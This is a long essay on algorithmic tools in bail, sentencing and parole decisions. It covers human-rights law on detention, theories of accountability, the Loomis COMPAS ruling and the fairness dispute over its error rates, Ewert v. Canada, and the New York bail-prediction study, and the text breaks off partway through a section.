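# Who should decide about personal liberty: accountable humans, algorithms, and the place of automated case-law analysis

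## Decisions about liberty, and what it means to answer for them

A liberty decision is an official decision to detain a person, keep them detained or release them. Debates about using software in these decisions often concern bail, sentencing and parole. Judges and parole boards make the decisions under rules written by legislatures, and all three now use computer programs in this work. Some programs find earlier court rulings. Others estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence, and Louisiana has gone further with a parole law that makes such an estimate decisive.

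One question is when a human being must make a liberty decision and answer for it, and what goes wrong when nobody does. A narrower question is whether courts can freely use tools that only search and summarise past rulings while keeping other software out. Human judges make serious mistakes, jailing some people who would have caused no harm and releasing others who go on to hurt someone. Having a human decide therefore does not guarantee accuracy, so accuracy and accountability need to be considered separately.

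### Bail, sentencing and parole

The first decision is about bail. After an arrest and a charge, the trial may be months away, so a judge or magistrate decides whether the accused waits at home or in a cell. Release often carries conditions, such as a deposit of money or regular reporting to the police. The accused is still legally innocent, so the decision depends largely on predictions about what would happen after release. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a non-binding summary of rulings that the Court's registry keeps up to date, lists four acceptable reasons for refusing bail: the accused may fail to appear for trial, obstruct justice, commit further offences or cause public disorder. A person who is refused bail can usually appeal to a higher court or apply again later. A later application is stronger in one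 respect, because the Court treats the risk of flight as falling the longer the accused has been detained.

After a conviction, a judge, or in a few American states a jury, decides the penalty within limits the legislature has set. The sentence is for a past act, though judges also consider what the offender may do next. The main way to challenge a sentence is to appeal. Under European case law, the sentencing court's judgment counts as the judicial check on the imprisonment, and the prisoner has no right to further review unless the grounds for detention can change over time or a new issue arises, for instance when the authorities revoke a release on licence.

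Parole is release under supervision before the sentence ends. A parole board usually decides, and its members need not be judges. The prisoner's position is weaker here than at the other two stages because many legal systems grant a right to fair consideration but no right to release. A court that reviews a refusal tends to check whether the board followed the law and leave the merits to the board. Still, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* (2014), an interpretation by the expert body that monitors the main UN treaty on civil rights, rules out refusing parole on arbitrary grounds. The Committee also accepts that a prediction of the prisoner's future behaviour may be relevant, and parole decisions involved such predictions well before anyone automated them.

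### What the human-rights treaties require

That treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in force since 1976. Article 9 prohibits arbitrary arrest and detention. Anyone held on a criminal charge must be brought promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise ...". Every detained person, charged or not, also has the right to challenge the detention in court, which must decide without delay whether it is lawful and order release if it is not. A detention can comply with national law and still be arbitrary. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets "arbitrary" to include injustice, unpredictability and lack of due process, and holds that custody before trial must be reasonable and necessary in all the circumstances.

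Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, uses almost the same wording, and decades of litigation have made its requirements more specific. The European Court of Human Rights considers a wait of more than four days for the first hearing too long on its face. The hearing must take place even if the detainee does not ask for it, since someone whom the police have beaten, or who does not know the language, may be unable to ask. The judicial officer must be independent of the government and the parties, hear the detainee in person, weigh the circumstances for and against detention, and have the power to issue a binding order for release.

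The Court requires arguments for keeping someone in custody to refer to the facts of the case and the person's own circumstances, and they may not be "general and abstract". In *Piruzyan v. Armenia* (2012), it found that a law which refuses bail automatically, with no judicial control, is incompatible with Article 5. That ruling concerned a statute, but the same objection seems to apply to a score with automatic effect. But in *Grubnyk v. Ukraine* (2020), the Court found no violation where the law restricted bail but the judges had still given proper reasons for each detention order. The Court has also held that a body which reviews detention must be able to order release, not just recommend it.

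The drafters of 1950 and 1966 assumed that a judge would be a person, so neither article contains the phrase "human judge". Lawyers now argue over whether the articles implicitly require one. The question has become practical with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose.

### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who may be an individual or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, an auditor or a court. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense is narrower than calling a judge accountable when we mean little more than conscientious, and an observer can test whether it applies. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public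 administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition fits a courtroom well.

In decisions about liberty, accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone who can question it, correct it and impose consequences. This definition has five parts: a decider, reasons, a forum, a power of correction and consequences. Bovens counts correction as a consequence, since a forum may block or amend what the actor did. It is listed separately here because release matters more to a detained person than whether the judge is reprimanded. Two of Bovens's other points matter for software. Consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing something does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

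In an invented case, police arrest a roofer named Martin for burglary, and the prosecutor opposes bail. The judge hears that Martin missed two court dates last year and has been sleeping on friends' sofas. She refuses bail because she expects him to disappear before trial.

Her name is on the order, so Martin knows who decided. She has given two reasons, the missed dates and the lack of an address, and his lawyer can challenge both. The lawyer appeals with a hospital letter that explains one missed date. The appeal judges quickly reject the second reason, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that the mere absence of a fixed residence does not create a danger of flight. They decide that one unexplained absence is not enough to detain Martin and release him on condition that he reports to the police every week.

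Consequences are the weakest part of a judge's accountability. A judge whose decision is reversed may be embarrassed, but judicial independence normally protects her from dismissal over an honest mistake. That protection is right, since a judge who feared for her job after every release would release few people. The heavier consequence falls on the state, because Article 5 gives the victim of a detention that breaches it an enforceable right to compensation.

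Now suppose a program reads Martin's record and prints "high risk of failing to appear", and under the city's rules this label keeps him in jail. Engineers wrote the program, a company sold it, the city council adopted it and a clerk typed in the data, but none of them considered Martin's case.

Whether Martin gets reasons depends on the program's design. If it is a simple points sheet, the jail can show him that he got four points for two missed dates and one for the missing address. This explains his total but does not justify holding a man with that total, and nobody at the jail has the job of justifying it. If the program is a neural network, which learns its internal weights from examples, he may learn nothing even from the arithmetic. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion column by computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, argues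 that a person in Martin's position needs to know what data the system used, where the data came from and what logic led to the output.

The hospital letter is a harder problem because the program has no field for it and there is no hearing at which the lawyer could present it. According to the same column, such a system treats a defendant as a member of a group with similar records and has no access to facts that set the individual apart. An appeal court could correct this if the law lets it consider whether the label fits the defendant, but not if it may check only whether the clerk entered the record correctly.

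A program cannot suffer consequences, so they have to fall on the people and institutions around it. Voters can remove the council, for example, and a court can order the city to pay. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state that authorises private bodies to detain people remains responsible for how they use that power, and a government that buys its software from a company would find it hard to argue that it is less responsible. So automation does not remove all accountability at once. The person who weighed the case and the chance to argue with that person go first, while correction and consequences survive only to the extent that the law assigns them to somebody.

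### When nobody answers, and when the wrong person does

An accountability gap arises when a decision harms someone and no person or body can properly be made to answer for it. The idea owes much to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the premise that we hold people responsible only for what they could control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose otherwise. This works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results when it performs as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.

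Machines that learn while in use make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the failure, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The error is not a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face cases in which blaming anyone would be unjust.

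The argument applies less widely in criminal courts than its frequent citation might suggest. Matthias limits it to machines that learn, and says that every line of a conventional program can be inspected and the programmer can rightly answer for mistakes. Many of the scores used in criminal courts come from fixed lists of weighted questions. If nobody answers for Martin's detention under a points sheet, that is because an organisation split the work among many people and gave none of them the duty to explain the result. A legislature could fix that without any advance in computer science. Matthias also relies on the absence of supervision. One of his examples is a cancer detector for rural areas with no senior pathologist, whereas a criminal court already has a judge. He also concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still answer for selling it without proper warnings. By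 the same reasoning, officials who adopt a program with a known error rate might answer for adopting it, because they controlled that decision even if they could not control what happened afterwards.

People can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which shields the system and the people who designed and managed it. Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and misleading readings led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported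 human error. Elish does not deny that the operators erred, but she argues that the attention on them hid the roles of the control room's designers, the managers who had ignored a recurring fault, and lax regulators.

Her evidence, accident histories and the press coverage of them, establishes that such misplaced blame occurs but not how often. A judge also differs somewhat from a reactor operator, because a judge has legal authority to reject the machine's output and a duty to give reasons. Still, the concept identifies a weakness in a popular remedy, the "human in the loop", in which a person must review a system's output and make the final decision. A judge who has three minutes per case and no way to find out how a score was produced formally meets that requirement. When a decision goes wrong, the accountability gap appears closed because a judge's name is on the order, but that judge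 may have had little real chance to decide differently.

### A ladder of machine involvement

How much control a person keeps depends on the task the machine performs. In *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?*, a JURIST commentary on risk prediction in criminal courts, Tuğba Tosun Çobanoğlu wants algorithms to stay "assistive rather than determinative". Most people in the debate would agree, but the distinction is vague, because a list of old rulings and a printed instruction to detain can both pass as assistance. Engineers have long used finer scales. Elish cites one from 2000 with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input, but five levels are enough for decisions about liberty.

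| Rung | What the software produces | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | Past rulings that match a query | Reading them, judging their relevance, deciding the case |
| 2. Summarising | A digest of past rulings | Checking the digest against the originals, deciding the case |
| 3. Scoring | An estimate about the individual | Working out what the estimate means and what weight it deserves |
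| 4. Recommending | A proposed outcome, such as release without cash bail | Accepting the proposal or departing from it |
| 5. Deciding | The outcome | At most, a review afterwards |

The material on the first two rungs is precedent, meaning earlier court rulings that later courts must or may follow. Case-law analysis uses software to find, compare or summarise precedents. Some products also predict how a court will rule, and those belong on a higher rung. Between the second rung and the third, the subject changes from the law to the defendant. The computer scientists in Communications of the ACM welcome precedent search as a way to save lawyers' time, but they want a full account of the inner workings of any system that advises on bail, sentencing or parole.

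The third and fourth rungs, risk scores and recommendations, are easy to confuse. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. A recommendation adds a view about how much risk is too much. For example, a score might put a person's chance of missing court at 20 per cent, but a proposal to detain everyone at 20 per cent is a policy that somebody chose. Labels can blur this difference. In an experiment the column cites, mock jurors who saw categories such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them, so a labelled score may already push its reader towards an outcome. A human decision that departs from a recommendation is called an override.

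A program's rung depends on how it is used. The same score can advise a judge in one state and bind a parole board in another. The rung set by statute can also differ from the one in practice. If a judge signs every recommendation without reading it, the program has moved from the fourth rung to the fifth.

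## The Loomis case: a risk score in a Wisconsin sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of a man whose judge had cited a risk score when sending him to prison. The company behind the scoring program kept its method secret, so the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge saw the score but didn't know how the program had calculated it. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to continue considering such scores, under conditions.

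### The sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting and alleged that he had driven the car. Loomis denied any role in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, recklessly endangering safety and two firearms offences, but the plea deal still allowed the judge to take them into account as what Wisconsin lawyers call "read in" charges.

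The judge ordered a presentence investigation report, which gives a sentencing court background on the offender. It came with an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe, now called equivant. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. The program uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, their risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

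The presentence report warned against using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to punish them. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision after release, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half.

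Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even whether it came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request, saying the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. The case went to the state Supreme Court, where no justice dissented.

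### Loomis's three objections

Loomis based his appeal on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued first that he could not check the COMPAS result without knowing how the tool weighs its factors, which Northpointe keeps as a trade secret. American courts must sentence people on accurate information, and in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) the US Supreme Court found a due-process violation where a judge imposed a death sentence partly on material that the defence had never seen. Loomis said his position was similar.

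The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis could check what went into the program. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including one that recorded twelve previous arrests, and he could have corrected any errors. He could also have argued that other facts made the score a poor guide. He and the judge had the same copy of the report. *Privatizing Sentencing*, a Columbia Law Review article about private risk-assessment software, gives this equal access as part of the reason he lost.

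That answer deals with secrecy between the judge and the defendant but not with the accuracy of the method, since a score is no more reliable when the judge also doesn't know how it was calculated. If the true number of arrests had been eight, Loomis could have corrected the figure, but he could not have found out whether the correction should lower his score by three points or by none. He also could not argue that the program gave arrests too much weight.

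The research before the court was mixed. A New York study had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. In California, a 2007 report found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Nobody had completed such a study for Wisconsin, and the justices said they were in no position to evaluate the science. A later review in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) cites a survey of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that scored 0.64 to 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1, so these tools predict better than chance, but their accuracy is limited.

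Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. COMPAS estimates risk by comparing a person with a group that has a similar record, and Northpointe concedes in its user guide that the tool does not predict individual behaviour. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offence.

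The justices agreed that a score which decided the sentence would raise a due-process problem, but thought that a score weighed alongside other facts gave the judge a fuller picture of the individual. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected similar discretion from judges. This answer is partly reasonable, because judges also reason from groups. When a judge refuses probation to someone who has failed on it before, she is relying on what people with such records tend to do. But the defendant can dispute that generalisation in open court and explain why his own failures were different.

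The last objection concerned sex, and the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis believed that the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men with men and women with women. The court held that either method improved accuracy, because men reoffend more often on average and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report research that supports part of this reasoning, finding that treating women like men can exaggerate women's risk. The court added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

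Accuracy might not have been enough to justify using gender in the risk score if Loomis had claimed a violation of his constitutional right to equal protection of the laws. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court relied on that right to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to justify the difference. Loomis cited the case but brought no equal-protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not decide the point.

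### Permitted uses, barred uses and warnings

Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what conditions to set, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that scores should not affect the length of a sentence because punishment has purposes other than preventing reoffending, and a forecast of future crime does not show how much punishment a past crime deserves.

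Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now set out these limits in writing, together with five warnings:

- The company has treated its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot learn how the program weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores place a disproportionate number of minority offenders in the higher-risk categories.
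- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The line between permitted and barred uses is hard to apply. For an offender on the border between probation and prison, a finding that community supervision would be unsafe is in practice a decision to imprison. The two uses overlapped in Loomis's case, where Judge Horne mentioned the score while explaining why he was ruling out probation.

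Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, because relying on it means depending on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but an appeals court would struggle to enforce it, because a transcript may show that a judge mentioned a score but seldom shows how much the judge depended on it.

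### The dispute over error rates

The warning about minority offenders reflects a controversy that began seven weeks before the ruling, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016). The team analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and accused risk-scoring software of bias against Black defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes the main finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to have been misclassified as higher risk. White defendants were more often wrongly labelled low risk.

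Northpointe rejected the analysis, but the two sides measured fairness differently. ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning how often the tool classed people who did not reoffend as likely to do so. Northpointe defended its scores on predictive parity, which requires a high-risk label to be right equally often for both groups.

A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and half of Group A but only a fifth of Group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend.

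| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| People labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 300 of 500, or 60% | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

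People labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the tool has predictive parity. But among people who do not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in Group B.

The difference comes from the reoffending rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of those reoffenders whom the tool catches, and *v* the share of high-risk labels that are right. Then:

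false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool catches nobody or its high-risk labels are never wrong. Allowing only 50 false positives in Group A would bring its rate down to 10 per cent. If the tool still caught 300 reoffenders there, the label would be right 86 per cent of the time in Group A and 60 per cent in Group B. Keeping the label right 60 per cent of the time in both groups would mean catching only 75 of Group A's 500 reoffenders. Each choice treats somebody worse, and arithmetic cannot determine which is fair.

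Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that this defence of COMPAS treats arrests as a measure of crime. The data record arrests, and no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes. If the police arrest members of Group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 50 and 20 per cent comes from policing. The formula still holds, but equal accuracy in predicting arrests would no longer mean equal accuracy in predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue, from their own analysis of the ProPublica data, that statistical models of this type worsen the racial bias already in the data.

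The Wisconsin warning mentions that some studies have raised questions about race, but a sentencing judge cannot tell from it whether to discount a Black defendant's score, or by how much.

### Can a judge answer for a secret score?

Judge Horne was responsible for the sentence, and an appeal court could review what he said about the crime and Loomis's record. However, if asked why COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, he could have pointed to the answers on the form but not explained how they produced the score.

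The appeal court also had difficulty finding out how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court turned it down over the objection of Abrahamson, who wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

A judge can still answer for the choice to use a number. Courts accept laboratory results from machines that no judge could build, and a judge can defend relying on them by pointing to the machine's track record and known errors. Abrahamson wanted to require something similar for risk scores, with judges discussing on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. The majority opinion, which she joined, requires less. The judge must name other factors that support the sentence, which makes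 the judge answerable for the rest of the reasoning but leaves the score largely unexamined.

The state's best reply is that the score made no difference. Judge Horne said so, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. On that view, the program's defects did not harm Loomis.

The reply has weaknesses. The judge gave his assurance after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can check it. People may also misjudge what influenced them. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other information. The danger may be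 smaller than she feared, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

Judge Horne also said that the score "reinforced" his view of the other factors. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which he had already considered, so a high score may have led him to count the same arrests twice. Without the weights, nobody could tell how much independent information the score contained.

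An Arizona appeal court took a stricter view of a different kind of AI material, as Brown (2026) describes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. A victim's family showed the sentencing judge a video in which an AI-generated likeness of the dead man expressed forgiveness. The judge praised it as genuine and imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter. In September 2026 the appeal court ordered a new sentencing because the judge had relied on unreliable material and this had made the hearing unfair, even though the court could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence. The case differs from Loomis's because the video attributed invented words to a real person, but it shows that an appeal court can act without measuring how much the material influenced the judge.

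### Who has to show that the tool works?

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, according to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Some judges elsewhere have had doubts, including a Michigan Supreme Court justice who cited Loomis in a 2021 opinion and found it unclear what measuring the accuracy of a COMPAS prediction would mean. A high-risk label is harder to refute than a factual record, such as a count of arrests, because a person who never offends again may be one of the exceptions the estimate allowed for. Only results for many people can show whether the tool works, and a single defendant rarely has them.

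Iowa's courts nevertheless expect the defendant to find evidence that a tool is unsound. In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), a risk tool had rated Demetrias Martin, who was convicted of robbery, high for violence. His lawyer objected that he could not challenge the rating without knowing the questions, the answers or the criteria. The sentencing judge did not know them either and gave the score minimal weight. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the sentence without citing Loomis. It held that a judge may consider a score if the defendant knew about it in advance and presented no evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the tool. The defence could have called the presentence report's author as a witness or asked for more time. It is fair to criticise the lawyer for this, but the author of such a report may know no more than the judge about how a tool reaches its results.

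Iowa's appeal judges have since heard several more challenges. In *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025), a prisoner complained to the Iowa Court of Appeals that his assessment counted his unemployment before prison, although he now had a job inside, and he lost. In another 2025 case, the same court did not reach the merits because the defendant had not properly raised the objection at sentencing. But the defendant in *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025) won resentencing. He argued that the judge had failed to recognise that judges have discretion over whether to consider the risk information, and the court vacated his sentences and sent the case back.

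In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put the burden on the institution. Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner from the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had complained about five tests that the federal prison service used to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and potential for violence. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and chances of temporary leave. Ewert argued that no research had established that the tests were valid for Indigenous people.

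The judges declared, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken the law. Its governing statute requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate, and it had not done so. Ewert did not have to prove that the tests were biased or wrong about him. A digest of the ruling in Law Times adds that the same statute acknowledges systemic discrimination against Indigenous people in the prison system. The judges therefore expected the service to address a credible, long-standing concern that the tests made this discrimination worse. meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported that the service now had to check the tests for cultural bias or stop using them.

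The two rulings are compatible because Ewert won his declaration under a Canadian statute, while Loomis relied on a constitutional right to a fair sentencing. A declaration does not release anyone, but it identifies who must check the tool, and that body has the staff and prisoners' records to do so. Wisconsin's corrections department had used COMPAS statewide since 2012 without a completed study of how well it worked there. A duty like the Canadian one would have made the department answer for that omission, whereas *Loomis* made it one of the warnings that a judge must read.

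## The New York City bail study: would an algorithm have decided better?

The best-known evidence for letting an algorithm decide about liberty comes from bail hearings in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on the city's past cases and simulated letting it choose which defendants to release. In the simulation, the program could have sharply reduced either missed court dates or the number of people in jail. The study compared the program with working judges on hundreds of thousands of local cases, and the court in *Loomis* had no evidence of this kind.

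The New York study is an early result, from data that ended in 2013, and no court released anyone based on the program's predictions. Economists have since reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions, and other researchers have studied judges elsewhere in the United States. These later studies largely confirm that many judges predict badly, but it is less clear that a program should replace all of them.

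### A decision that depends on one prediction

Researchers can rarely say whether a judge decided well, because judges pursue several aims at once. A sentence is supposed to punish and deter as well as protect the public, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may not have made a mistake. Bail in New York was simpler because judges were meant to consider whether the defendant would return to court, not whether he might commit another crime. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe the decision this way in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and add that such predictions are hard for everyone, including experienced judges.

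Missed court dates also depend less on policing than the arrest data in the COMPAS dispute, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi advise more confidence in studies that use missed court dates.

The New York data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The program used facts from each file, such as age, current charge and criminal record, to estimate the probability that the defendant would miss court. Its method, called gradient-boosted trees, combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before. The trees are built one after another, and each corrects errors made by the earlier ones.

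Hardly any court uses software of this kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for assessing crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board, while COMPAS appears to be close to a simple weighted sum. The New York result is therefore evidence about what a purpose-built program might do with good data, but it doesn't show that the scores courts buy are reliable.

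### The defendants nobody released

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 800 people and jails 200. Of the 800 released, 80 (10 per cent) miss court. A program proposes releasing some of the 200. To judge that proposal, we would need to know how many of them would have come to court, but nobody can know because they were in jail. Economists call this the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or label, exists only for the people the judge selected for release.

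The judge saw things that are not in the file. Perhaps one defendant said he would never come back, and another had a mother in court who promised to drive him. If the judge read such signs well, the 200 jailed defendants are riskier than their records suggest. Based on how released defendants with similar records behaved, 20 of them would have missed court, and releasing them all would raise the number of missed dates from 80 to 100. But the true figure might be 80 of the 200, which would bring the total to 160.

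The study avoided much of this problem because judges got their cases largely by chance. New York assigns judges to courtrooms by shift, as The Jerusalem Post explained in a report on later research, so over thousands of cases a strict judge and a lenient one see much the same mix of people. Suppose the strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and the lenient one releases 900 of another 1,000. The court knows how all 900 behaved. Researchers can then have the program pick 100 of those 900 to jail, starting with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 800 released, the same number as the strict judge released.

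| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge's releases, minus the program's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Missed court | 80 | 110 | 65 |
| Share of those released who missed court | 10% | 12.2% | 8.1% |

In these invented figures, 45 of the 100 people the program picked had missed court. The last column has 65 missed court dates, compared with 80 for the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail. The comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved, because all 900 people were free.

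This method cannot cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions about how much the judges saw that was not in the files. The main results depend partly on such assumptions, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed.

### What else the judge may have wanted

Even with complete data on every defendant, a test that counts only missed court dates could judge judges unfairly, because they may have other aims. A judge might release a mother of three, despite a high risk that she will miss court, because jail would put her children in care. Her release counts as an error under this test, even though the judge may have seen the risk and thought it worth taking. Economists call such uncounted aims omitted payoffs.

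New York's narrow rule on bail reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a judge may care about a defendant's job or family without saying so. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program's gains remained when they took account of employment and marital status. The program could also achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities, so a wish to treat the races more equally does not explain the judges' lower accuracy.

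### What the simulation found

New York's judges responded to risk, but only to a limited extent. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the results, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent.

The additional people whom stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, including the low end. If these judges had simply been more cautious, the additional people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the accusation was serious. A shoplifter who has skipped court five times may seem harmless next to a first offender accused of robbery, but the shoplifter could well be more likely to miss the next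 court date.

The simulated rule ranks defendants by predicted risk and jails those with the highest risk first. With the jailing rate held at the judges' level, it cut crime, which here mainly means failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent. With the rate of missed court dates held at the judges' level instead, it cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

A city could choose either policy or something in between, but it could not get the full benefit of both. If it jails 200 of every 1,000 defendants and has 100 missed court dates, the first policy would at best cut missed dates to about 75 with 200 people still in jail. The second would at best cut the number in jail to about 116, with 100 missed dates.

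The researchers trained a second program to imitate the judges' decisions rather than predict who would miss court, and it still did better than the judges. Such a program follows the judges' general habits but leaves out their departures from them. If those departures had mostly reflected insight into individual defendants, leaving them out should have made the results worse.

Similar methods have produced an even larger estimate for parole. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* concluded that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate with no increase in arrests, either overall or for violent felonies. The researchers had an extra check on selective labels because some prisoners whom the board had refused were later released when their sentences ended, so the predictions could be compared with what these people did. However, the study measured arrests,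 so it faces the difficulty that measuring failure to appear avoids.

### Mistakes that no set of priorities can excuse

Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, published a test that assumes much less and applied it to the same New York data. The test allows for judges with unusual but consistent priorities. For example, a judge who strongly dislikes jailing anyone would release many people but would still jail the riskiest first.

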